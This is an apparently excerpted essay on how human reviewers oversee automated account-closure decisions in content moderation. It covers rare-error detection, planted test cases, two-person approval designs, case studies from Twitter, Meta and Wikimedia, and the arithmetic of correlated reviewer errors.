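People also miss things when no software is advising them, and they miss a larger share when the things they are looking for are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were also much quicker to decide that a display had no tool in it when tools were rare.

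Experts also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the setting changed too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same problem in people trained to search bags.

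In a queue of proposed account closures, the rare target reviewers must find is the innocent user. Suppose software proposes 10,000 closures and reviewers miss errors at the rates in the 2005 experiment. If half the proposals are wrong, reviewers miss 350 of 5,000 errors. If the software improves until only 1% are wrong, they miss 30 of 100. The software then makes one-fiftieth as many errors, but about one-twelfth as many reach users. Users are much better off, though each remaining error is more likely to get past the reviewer. The real rates in moderation will differ, because finding a tool in a picture is a different task from working out what someone meant.

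Some kinds of wrongful flag are far rarer than others. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly sees satire mistaken for hate speech may therefore catch that error but miss a rarer one, such as the month's only wrongful flag involving a hacked account.

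Lapses of attention probably explain many of these misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. A reviewer's mind can easily wander during a long shift of almost identical, valid flags. The experiment doesn't show how quickly a particular company's staff tire, but the company can find out by comparing how many known errors they catch in their first hour and their last.

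Making searchers wait before they can answer has not eliminated the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, according to the account of earlier research in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at didn't reduce the effect either. A minimum review time may therefore do little to help reviewers notice rare mistakes.

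### When reviewers improve on the software

Reviewers can miss many errors and still be useful, so a company needs to know whether people and software together decide better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a reviewer does in moderation.

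The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an AI of equal accuracy across several tasks, including detecting fake hotel reviews, which is close to moderation.

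| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who struggled to spot fake reviews had little basis for deciding when to trust it.

Generative AI doesn't seem to have changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30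 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The 2024 analysis found that showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. A platform shouldn't assume that a fluent explanation helps reviewers find errors, since it may just persuade them.

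Overall accuracy can also undervalue a reviewer, because it counts every error equally. Suppose software proposes 1,000 account closures and 20 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 15 of those 20 but also rejects 25 valid ones, so accuracy falls from 98% to 97%. Under the earlier assumptions, a wrongful closure does harm equal to the cost of 2,000 reviews, and a missed violation does harm equal to the cost of 500. Total harm therefore falls from 40,000 to 22,500, measured in the cost of one review, and the reviews themselves add only 1,000. By this measure the reviewer is well worth employing, even though she lowers overall accuracy.

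### Green's case against oversight rules

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They accept bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

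His second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court should have examined the score's accuracy more closely. He argues that officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

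A platform could misuse human review in the same way. It might launch a classifier that is wrong about one account in ten and tell everyone who complains that trained staff approve each closure.

Reviewers do sometimes catch the machine's errors, however. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening algorithm's errors. Review is most promising when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. She might know that there is a protest that weekend, or learn from the user that someone had stolen his password. If she sees only the post and the policy that the model has already read, she has to be better than the model at interpreting them, and for some kinds of content she won't be.

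Dividing the work between software and reviewer may also help. Software could collect an account's recent posts about a journalist, and the reviewer could decide only whether they amount to a threat. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that split tasks between people and AI had better results, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two performed better alone. The analysis doesn't establish that the split caused the improvement, but splitting the work would at least give the reviewer a question she can answer without checking the software's work.

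Green's second objection still applies to any company that hasn't tested its reviewers. Such a company shouldn't present review as a safeguard until it can show how many of the machine's errors its reviewers catch.

### Why an override rate of 2% is not enough

Suppose two companies each receive 10,000 proposed closures from their software, and reviewers at both reject 2%. Company A has an excellent model and careful reviewers, while Company B has a much worse model and reviewers who approve almost everything. To tell these situations apart, each company adds 100 proposals it knows are wrong. The other rows of the table exclude these planted cases.

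| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful closures proposed | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful closures rejected | 190 | 190 |
| Valid closures rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongful closures approved | 10 | 810 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 95 | 19 |

A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the companies apart. Their scores on the planted errors differ by far more than chance would explain. A score of 95 out of 100 suggests a true catch rate of roughly 89% to 98%, and a score of 19 suggests roughly 12% to 28%.

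Company B can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. If they rejected 190 wrongful closures and catch about 19% of errors, the software must have proposed about 190 / 0.19 = 1,000, so about 810 innocent users lost their accounts. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, reviewers will appear to catch a larger share than they do, and the company will underestimate how many wrongful closures they missed.

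Some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Setting a quota for overrides in response would be a mistake. If Company A required its reviewers to reject 5% of proposals, they would have to reject 500, of which at most 200 could be wrongful closures, so at least 300 accounts that deserved closure would stay open. The override rate is more useful as a warning sign. If it drops from 6% to 2% after a model update, someone should find out whether the model improved or the reviewers began to trust it more.

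### How to run the tests

Planted cases need to look like real ones. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names and matching records, and no radiologist reported noticing one. They also blocked the planted scans from any official interpretation. A moderation team needs a similar precaution so that approving a planted closure doesn't disable anyone's account. It should plant valid closures as well as wrongful ones, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

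Airports already test their screeners routinely, using software that inserts fictitious guns or explosives into the images of travellers' bags and tells screeners at once when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

Planted cases may also make reviewers more accurate, in addition to measuring their accuracy. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers and feedback helped the students find more of the rare Ts, with no significant rise in false alarms. But they improved mainly at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. Planting only misread jokes therefore probably wouldn't make a company's reviewers better at noticing hacked accounts.

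Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case. Planted cases are useful as a test even if they don't improve performance, though a company's catch rate may fall if it stops planting them.

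Blind second decisions by a specialist, suggested earlier as a fairer way to grade reviewers, can also show how many wrongful closures reviewers approve in real cases. In a random sample of 200 approved closures, the specialist would expect to find about 17 wrongful ones at Company B and probably none at Company A. The specialist can also be wrong, and may miss the same things as the first reviewer, so someone should examine any disagreement more closely before recording an error.

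Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the most easily misread, because a slow decision may only mean the reviewer was distracted. Comparing the time reviewers spend on approvals with the time they spend on rejections is more informative. If approvals keep getting faster while the cases stay the same length, reviewers may have stopped looking for errors.

### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

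Most review tools show the software's verdict along with the case, so the reviewer begins by deciding whether to agree. A tool can instead hide the verdict until she has recorded her own. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them an algorithm's suggestion improved the results. He considers the approach promising but doubts that design changes can fully fix human oversight.

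The extra time depends on what reviewers do now. For example, a case might take eight minutes to read properly and another 30 seconds to record a first judgement, and one case in ten might need three more minutes because the reviewer and the software disagree.

| Method | Average time per case | Time for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, reviewer skims the evidence | 3 minutes | 50 hours |
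| Verdict first, reviewer reads everything | 8 minutes | 133 hours |
| Own judgement first | 8.8 minutes | 147 hours |

Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's takes about 10% longer than a careful review and nearly three times as long as skimming. Most of the extra time over skimming goes to reading that reviewers should have been doing anyway, so if a company finds the method far too slow, its reviewers probably weren't reading the evidence.

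Even when the software's verdict is hidden, a reviewer can infer it if every case in the queue is a proposed closure. The company can mix in accounts that the software didn't flag, which would also make innocent users less rare in the queue. Adding one such account for every ten proposals would increase the workload by about 10%. That is hard to justify for spam comments, but for permanent account closures it would add less than a minute per case.

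## How four-eyes review is arranged

Four-eyes review requires two people to each examine and approve an action before it takes effect. It guards against both error and malice, since even a well-equipped reviewer will approve some wrongful account closures, and a dishonest one could close an account out of spite.

Catching honest mistakes requires the second reviewer to form her own view of the evidence, because otherwise she will probably repeat the first reviewer's error. Stopping misuse by an insider requires software that prevents anyone from completing the action alone. A company can meet one requirement without the other. Two colleagues may discuss every case carefully even though each can close any account alone, and a system that requires two logins may get the second from someone who approves everything without reading it.

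### Eleven minutes in 2017

On 2 November 2017, President Donald Trump's Twitter account went offline for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then said a customer-support employee had deactivated the account on their last day, according to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017).

Bahtiyar Duysak, a contract worker from Germany, later told TechCrunch that he was responsible. According to Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump’s Account* (2017), he received an alert near the end of his final shift that someone had reported Trump's account, and he started the deactivation. The account went offline hours later, and nobody explained the delay. Duysak called the episode a mistake and said he hadn't done anything he "wasn't authorized to do". Twitter would not confirm that it was him.

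A former senior employee says in BuzzFeed News' *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President's Twitter Account* that hundreds of Twitter workers had enough access to deactivate an account with one click. Twitter knew that someone could abuse this access and had discussed a "two keys" rule for verified or high-profile accounts, but never introduced one. A former employee told Newton (2017), in *Trump's account was deactivated after years of employees warning Twitter*, that departing staff had already deleted other people's accounts on their last day, though the company had caught each case quickly.

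Several former employees defended the fast tools because support staff need to act at once if a hacker takes over a president's account. One thought the best a company could do was give access to as few people as possible and punish abuse harshly. Limiting access reduces the risk, but each person who has it can still act alone. The threat of dismissal also does little to deter someone who is leaving anyway. Another former employee Newton interviewed worried that a foreign state might recruit an insider to shut down accounts at a critical moment, and such a person might accept the risk of punishment.

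A second approver would probably have refused to deactivate Trump's account, and the delay suggests there was time to ask one. But requiring two people only for permanent closures would not have been enough. The whole incident lasted 11 minutes, so a worker who could still hide the account alone as an emergency measure could have done the same damage. For accounts this prominent, the one-person emergency tool should block logins and new posts but leave the account visible. That stops a hacker from posting, and hiding the account can wait for a second person. Twitter said it had added safeguards but declined to describe them, so it isn't publicly known whether they included a two-person rule.

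### Four designs

Suppose software proposes permanently closing a mayor's account for making a threat, and the company requires more than one person to approve the closure. The table gives one workable set of rules for each design.

| Design | Steps | What the second person sees | If they disagree | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second approval | One reviewer decides, then another approves or refuses | The evidence and the first reviewer's decision and reasons | The refusal wins | The account stays open |
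| Blind double review | Two reviewers decide separately | The evidence only | The account stays open, or gets a lighter penalty that both support | One approval isn't enough, so the account stays open |
| Blind review with a tiebreaker | Two reviewers decide separately, and a third joins if they differ | The evidence only | The third person decides | The account stays open until the third person decides |
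| Specialist panel | Several specialists read the file, record their views, then meet | The evidence, then the others' views at the meeting | The majority wins | The account stays open unless enough members have voted |

Second approval is the simplest arrangement to run, but the second reviewer starts from the first one's conclusion and may defer to it, much as reviewers defer to software. It defends well against a lone insider as long as the first reviewer can't choose who approves. Otherwise, an insider could get cases approved by a friend on the same shift who doesn't ask questions. The approval gate should therefore assign the second reviewer, preferably from another team.

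Blind double review removes the temptation to defer to the other reviewer, but the company has to decide what counts as agreement. If one reviewer wants to close the mayor's account and the other wants a 30-day suspension, both think at least a suspension is justified, so the company can suspend the account for 30 days. If both want to close it, one for a threat and the other for spam, they agree on the penalty but not on what the mayor did. The company should treat that as a disagreement, because it would otherwise give the mayor a reason that only one reviewer accepts.

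If two reviewers must agree before an account is closed, either can prevent a wrongful closure, but a careless or sympathetic reviewer can also keep a dangerous user's account open. Adding a third reviewer to break ties removes that veto, and closure still requires two approvals. This adds little work if disagreements are rare. If reviewers disagree on one case in ten, 1,000 cases take 2,100 reviews instead of 2,000. The third reviewer should see both sets of reasons, because the dispute often depends on one fact, such as whether the user was quoting someone. Removing the first two reviewers' names makes it harder for the third to side with the more senior one.

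A panel makes sense when no single reviewer knows enough to decide a case. One member might understand the local dialect and another the election law that applies to a mayor's account. Panels are slow, though. Junior members may also follow the most senior person, so each member should record a view before the meeting. One member has to be accountable for the decision, because otherwise everyone can attribute it to the panel.

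In every design, the account stays open if time runs out or nobody is free to review the closure. The company can still freeze a dangerous account while it waits, under the freeze rules described earlier.

### Whether an AI can be one of the two

When software proposes each closure and a person approves it, there is only one human reviewer, and she is checking the software's own proposal. A company might still claim that this is four-eyes review.

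A different AI model that read the evidence afresh would be more useful. It might catch an honest mistake, although two models trained on similar material can misread the same joke. It could also stop some misuse, for example by holding any attempt to deactivate a president's account until someone cites the rule the president broke. But an insider who can edit the model's instructions can bypass the check, and nobody can hold a model responsible for a bad decision. It is safer to keep the requirement that two people approve an action, and let the AI only refer the approved action to a third person.

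EU law requires review by two people in one narrow area, remote biometric identification, under Article 14(5) of the AI Act. These systems identify people by comparing biometric data, such as a face, with a reference database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, as the European Commission's *Recital 17* explains. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance software company. The reviewers confirm who the person is, but the article doesn't require them to agree on what should happen next.

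Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The requirement doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for this kind of system.

Article 14(5) does not govern ordinary moderation, because tools that classify posts or recognise known images don't identify people by their bodies. A platform could come within the rule if it used face recognition to find out who appears in a violent video. The European Commission lists a similar system as in scope, one that identifies the person in an internet picture by comparing it with a database of other online pictures. Checking that a user's selfie matches their identity document is verification, which the Commission places outside the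 definition.

### Meta's cross-check

Meta's cross-check programme is the best-documented attempt by a large platform to add a second review before it acts. Meta stated in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that the programme is meant to prevent over-enforcement, its term for wrongful actions. From 2020, Meta ranked most cases in the queue by how sensitive the user or organisation was and how severe the alleged violation and potential penalty were, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

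The programme has two parts. Sensitive Entity Secondary Review relies on lists of users and organisations, and General Secondary Review can cover posts by people not on any list. Meta called the list-based part Early Response Secondary Review until April 2024.

In December 2022, the Oversight Board concluded that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, because Meta had chosen the protected users largely according to its business interests. Meta had also failed to track whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate. The most serious problem was delay, because a protected user's post stayed fully visible during the extra review even after Meta had identified it as breaking the rules. The queue had a backlog, and Meta told the Board that decisions on these posts could take more than five days on average. The posts therefore stayed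 up when they were likely to spread fastest.

Five days is far too long to leave up a post that incites violence, but removing it on a single decision would defeat the purpose of the programme. A better default would be to require the second decision within hours and stop recommending the post to new readers in the meantime. If the first decision was wrong, the user would lose some reach for a few hours.

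Meta agreed to adopt 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, according to The Verge. Meta's report on the second half of 2025 describes some progress. Regional teams can now nominate people and organisations for protection before important local events, and can flag persistent rule-breakers for removal from the programme. Meta can also now compile figures on wrongful enforcement, but at the time of the report it was still checking them and had not decided how to publish them. It planned to spend 2026 working on a measure of how long violating posts spend at each stage of review. Until Meta publishes this measure, outsiders can't tell whether the five-day average has fallen.

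Meta describes cross-check as "additional levels of human review", as quoted by The Verge. This is not four-eyes review in the strict sense, because the description doesn't mean that two people must agree, and software may have made the first decision. Cross-check also does nothing when a reviewer clears a post that should come down.

### How Wikimedia bans someone

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has a clearer rule requiring multiple approvals for global bans. These bans cover a person, including any new accounts they create, across all the Foundation's projects. An archived copy of its *Office actions* describes them as a last resort that requires a complaint, an investigation, extensive review and "explicit approval by several Foundation staff members".

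The public learned more about the process in June 2019, when the Foundation banned Fram, an administrator on English Wikipedia, from that site for a year. The Foundation's statements, collected in Wikipedia's *Community response to the Wikimedia Foundation's ban of Fram/Official statements*, describe "sign-off by multiple levels of staff" who read the evidence from different angles. An investigation usually took about four weeks. About one in ten approaches to the trust and safety team became a case, and 48% of investigations over four years ended in action, including private warnings. The rest ended without any action, which suggests that staff didn't just endorse complaints. The figure doesn't show whether investigators dropped those cases or senior staff refused to approve a penalty.

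The approvals did little to persuade Wikipedia's volunteers that the ban was fair. By 30 June, 18 administrators had resigned or stopped editing over the ban. The Arbitration Committee, made up of elected volunteers who judge serious disputes, asked the Foundation to leave such cases to the community. The Foundation had kept the case from the committee partly because Fram had been hostile to it, so the committee would have appeared to have a conflict of interest. But Fram was also an outspoken critic of the Foundation, and an earlier warning had mentioned conflicts with its staff, so everyone who approved the ban also appeared to have a conflict of interest.

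Adding approvers from the same organisation can correct one person's error or stop them from acting on a grudge, but it can't remove an interest that all the approvers share. When the user is a critic of the company, at least one approver should come from outside it. This can be hard to arrange. The Foundation said its privacy obligations could prevent it from sharing evidence even with volunteers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

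At the Foundation, a trust and safety sub-group also handles government requests to remove terrorist content, while the legal team checks whether the law requires action, as Kolbe, EpicPupper and colleagues (2022) reported in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*. Because the lawyers answer a different question, they are less likely to repeat the sub-group's reasoning.

### What other services disclose

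There is little public evidence about second approvals. Miraheze, a small wiki host, states in *Bloqueio global* that its foundation's bans are "subject to review by the Director of Trust and Safety" and ultimately by its board. The rule doesn't clearly require this review before a ban takes effect, so the review may work more like an appeal.

Commercial platforms publish little about who else, if anyone, must approve an account closure. The two-reviewer rules at Uber and Meta described earlier became public through drivers' lawsuits and an Oversight Board case. A company that wants outsiders to trust its second approvals could publish how often the second reviewer refuses, although a low refusal rate, like a low override rate, would need careful interpretation.

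### Which actions are worth a second person

Suppose a service considers 10,000 permanent account closures a month, and each takes eight minutes to review properly. Reviewing every case twice would add about 1,330 hours, the work of eight full-time reviewers. If 200 of the accounts have a large audience, reviewing only those twice would add 27 hours.

Disabling an account with large reach deserves the extra time a second review takes, because the audience loses something too and because such accounts are attractive targets for a dishonest insider. Follower count is a convenient test but a poor one on its own, since a village flood-warning account may have 900 followers who all depend on it. Companies should also avoid choosing accounts by the revenue they bring in, which was close to the Oversight Board's complaint about cross-check. Someone who loses fifteen years of family photographs could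 fairly ask why a celebrity gets two reviewers and she gets one. The best answer is that her reviewer must have enough time and evidence to do the job, and that the company will add a second if the case is doubtful.

Bulk actions need a second person because one command can affect thousands of users. If a reviewer proposes closing 5,000 accounts that seem to belong to one spam network, the second person can check the rule that selected them and examine a random sample instead of rereading all 5,000 files. If a sample of 100 contains no mistakes, up to about 3% of the accounts, or 150, could still plausibly belong to innocent users. Closing the first few hundred and waiting for complaints before closing the rest would limit the damage. The threshold for requiring a second person should also apply to each reviewer's total actions for the day, so that nobody can avoid review by splitting 5,000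 closures into batches of 50.

Additions to a matching bank also need two people, because software repeats the decision on every copy. The second person should see the image without the first reviewer's label and name the rule it breaks. If both reviewers would remove the image but for different reasons, it shouldn't go into the bank until they agree on the reason.

Reversing a severe ban can be as dangerous as imposing one. An insider might take a bribe to restore a fraudster's account, or an honest reviewer might believe a plausible story from someone banned for exploiting children. Two people should therefore approve these reversals. When reviewers disagree, the usual default is to take no action, which in these cases could leave an innocent user locked out. A blind review with a tiebreaker therefore works better here than a rule that lets one reviewer block the reversal. If the deadline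 passes, the case should go to a senior reviewer who must decide it, because leaving it open would effectively reject the appeal.

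## How much a second reviewer adds

Requiring two people to approve a ban prevents some wrongful bans, but it also blocks some justified ones. Both numbers depend on how often each reviewer is wrong and how often both are wrong about the same case.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a share e of unjustified bans and wrongly rejects a share r of justified ones, and both shares are 10%. If both reviewers must approve, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, their errors are independent and:

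unjustified bans that go through = e² = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

justified bans that fail = 1 − (1 − r)² = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The second reviewer prevents nine in ten of the wrongful bans that one reviewer would have approved. But two reviewers also block nearly twice as many justified bans as one would, because a single mistaken rejection is enough to stop a ban.

Reviewers often get the same cases wrong. The correlation between their errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err together. The formulas become:

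unjustified bans that go through = e² + ρe(1 − e)

justified bans that fail = 1 − (1 − r)² − ρr(1 − r)

With a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' errors, 5.5% of unjustified bans go through and 14.5% of justified ones fail. The rates would be the same if one reviewer copied the other in half the cases and judged the rest independently.

A company can instead follow the majority of three reviewers. The majority is wrong when two or all three reviewers are wrong, so with independent errors its error rate is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 2.8%. The same formula gives the rate for justified bans, with r in place of e. The third reviewer only has to review cases where the first two disagree.

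| Rule | Unjustified bans that go through | Justified bans that fail | Reviews per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 1% | 19% | 2 |
| Both must approve, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 2 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.18 |
| Majority of three, correlation 0.5 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 2.09 |

The last row assumes that all three reviewers give the same answer in half the cases and judge the rest independently. Under that assumption, even a hundred reviewers would get about 5% of cases wrong.

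A company that requires two approvals for a ban can save some work by stopping at the first rejection. An unjustified proposed ban then takes 1.1 reviews on average, and a justified one takes 1.9.

### When a veto does more harm than good

Suppose software proposes 1,000 account closures, of which 100 are unjustified. As in earlier examples, a wrongful closure does as much harm as the cost of 2,000 reviews, and a missed violation as much as 500. A single reviewer lets 10 wrongful closures through and blocks 90 justified ones, for a total harm equal to the cost of 65,000 reviews. If a second, independent reviewer must also approve each closure, the two let only one wrongful closure through but block 171 justified ones, and the total rises to 87,500. If a majority of three independent reviewers decides instead, the total is 18,200.

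If reviewers are as likely to approve an unjustified closure as to reject a justified one, requiring a second approval reduces total harm only when the share of unjustified proposals is above m / (F + m), ignoring the cost of the review. Here F, the harm of a wrongful closure, is four times m, the harm of a missed violation, so the share has to be above 20%. Correlation between the reviewers' mistakes doesn't change this threshold, because it reduces the benefit and the damage of a second approval in the same proportion.

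The result depends heavily on what happens after a rejection. If the company suspends the account for a month instead of leaving it open, the harm from a blocked closure might be only 100, and a second approval would be worthwhile once about 5% of proposals were unjustified. A company that wants a strict two-person rule for closures therefore needs a lighter penalty or a tiebreaker for cases where reviewers disagree.

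### Why reviewers make the same mistake

In December 2021, a Facebook page posted an edited cartoon of the Pied Piper driving rats out of the Croatian city of Knin. The Oversight Board found that the rats stood for ethnic Serbs and that the cartoon celebrated a 1995 military operation that reportedly displaced and killed Serb civilians. Users reported the post 397 times. About 40 Croatian-speaking moderators, most of them reviewing appeals, decided that it broke no rule, and none escalated it, according to the Oversight Board's full decision.

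Even if each moderator had a 90% chance of missing the violation, all 40 would have missed it only 1.5% of the time if they had judged independently. The Board said they had all read the hate speech policy as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Clearer wording in the policy might have changed every decision, while adding another moderator with the same reading would not have helped.

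A shared rule can also produce wrongful removals. In another case, two Meta reviewers removed a post that the company's allowance for news reporting should have protected. Meta told the Oversight Board that it couldn't explain their mistake, and that it didn't require moderators to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation. But its policy on dangerous organisations required reviewers to remove a post if the user's intention was unclear, so two reviewers who found this post ambiguous would both have removed it, however carefully they read it.

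Two reviewers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same bad evidence. If a language model summarizes a post as a threat against the user's neighbour but omits that the user was quoting a song, two people who read only the summary will probably both approve the ban. They may make the same mistake with the original post if neither can see the surrounding conversation. Giving the second reviewer the full thread instead of the summary would make the two reviews more independent than hiding the first reviewer's name would.

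Some correlation between reviewers' errors will remain, because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020) observed at Facebook that human mistakes often correlate with task difficulty. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 2% of unjustified bans in easy cases and 42% in hard ones, and one case in five is hard. Each reviewer's average error rate is still 10%. Two reviewers who never see each other's work would both approve 3.6% of unjustified bans, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

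### Checking less because someone else is checking

Knowing that a colleague will check the same case can make people less careful. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested it in two experiments. Participants worked alone or with a partner on several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system. Some of those with partners believed that only the team's performance would count, while others expected individual feedback afterwards.

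Participants who had a partner and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Together, two such partners did no better than one person alone. Partners who expected individual feedback worked about as hard as people on their own, and their teams did better.

Loafing may not be the whole explanation. If people working alone found 60% of the failures and loafing cut each partner's rate to 45%, a pair would still find about 70% between them, provided their errors were independent. Either the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage.

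The lesson about feedback probably applies to moderation, where a reviewer may also assume that a colleague will catch what she misses. A company can test each reviewer separately on planted cases and tell her it does so. Recording her name in the log isn't enough if she knows nobody checks her decisions.

Reviewing a case after someone else has finished with it differs from monitoring a machine alongside a partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) provides better evidence on this sequential kind of review. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them.

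None of the 60 participants in the first experiment saw a partner's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working independently at the solo rate, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone. Similarly, a second approver stops more unjustified bans but also blocks more justified ones.

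In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but were made by a script. The script marked every target correctly for the first three-quarters of the session and then marked none. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. After the marks stopped, second inspectors still found about as many targets as people working alone.

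This is mildly reassuring about letting a second reviewer see the first decision. But the script never marked a harmless spot as a target, so the experiment didn't test whether people endorse a partner's false alarm, the closest equivalent to approving a colleague's wrongful ban. Cymek also describes an earlier study of document checking, in which people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked the document. They didn't do so when the colleague was less reliable. If the same is true of moderators, the risk is greatest when a respected senior reviewer decides first.

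### Double-checks in a children's hospital

Westbrook and colleagues studied double-checking in a children's hospital in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine, and the researchers compared the observations with the patients' records.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always complied, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as by saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" before a colleague had worked out the dose. The researchers found no significant link between these mandatory checks and fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are consistent with either a useful reduction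 in errors or a small increase.

When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may have known which doses needed a second look, or the nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful anyway. An observational study can't distinguish between these explanations. Other hospital research is mixed. An audit of public and private hospitals, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, linked double-checking to lower odds that a medication error would cause harm.

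Westbrook and colleagues found too few independent checks to determine whether such checks work. But they did show that a rule requiring two people can produce nearly perfect compliance with very little independent checking. A moderation log could likewise show two names on every ban even if the second reviewer rarely checked independently. The checks were also time-consuming, at 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

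An independent second opinion is more informative in moderation than in checking medication doses, because moderators may disagree about whether a joke is a threat, while nurses can usually work out the correct dose from the prescription. It is also harder in moderation to say which reviewer was right.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

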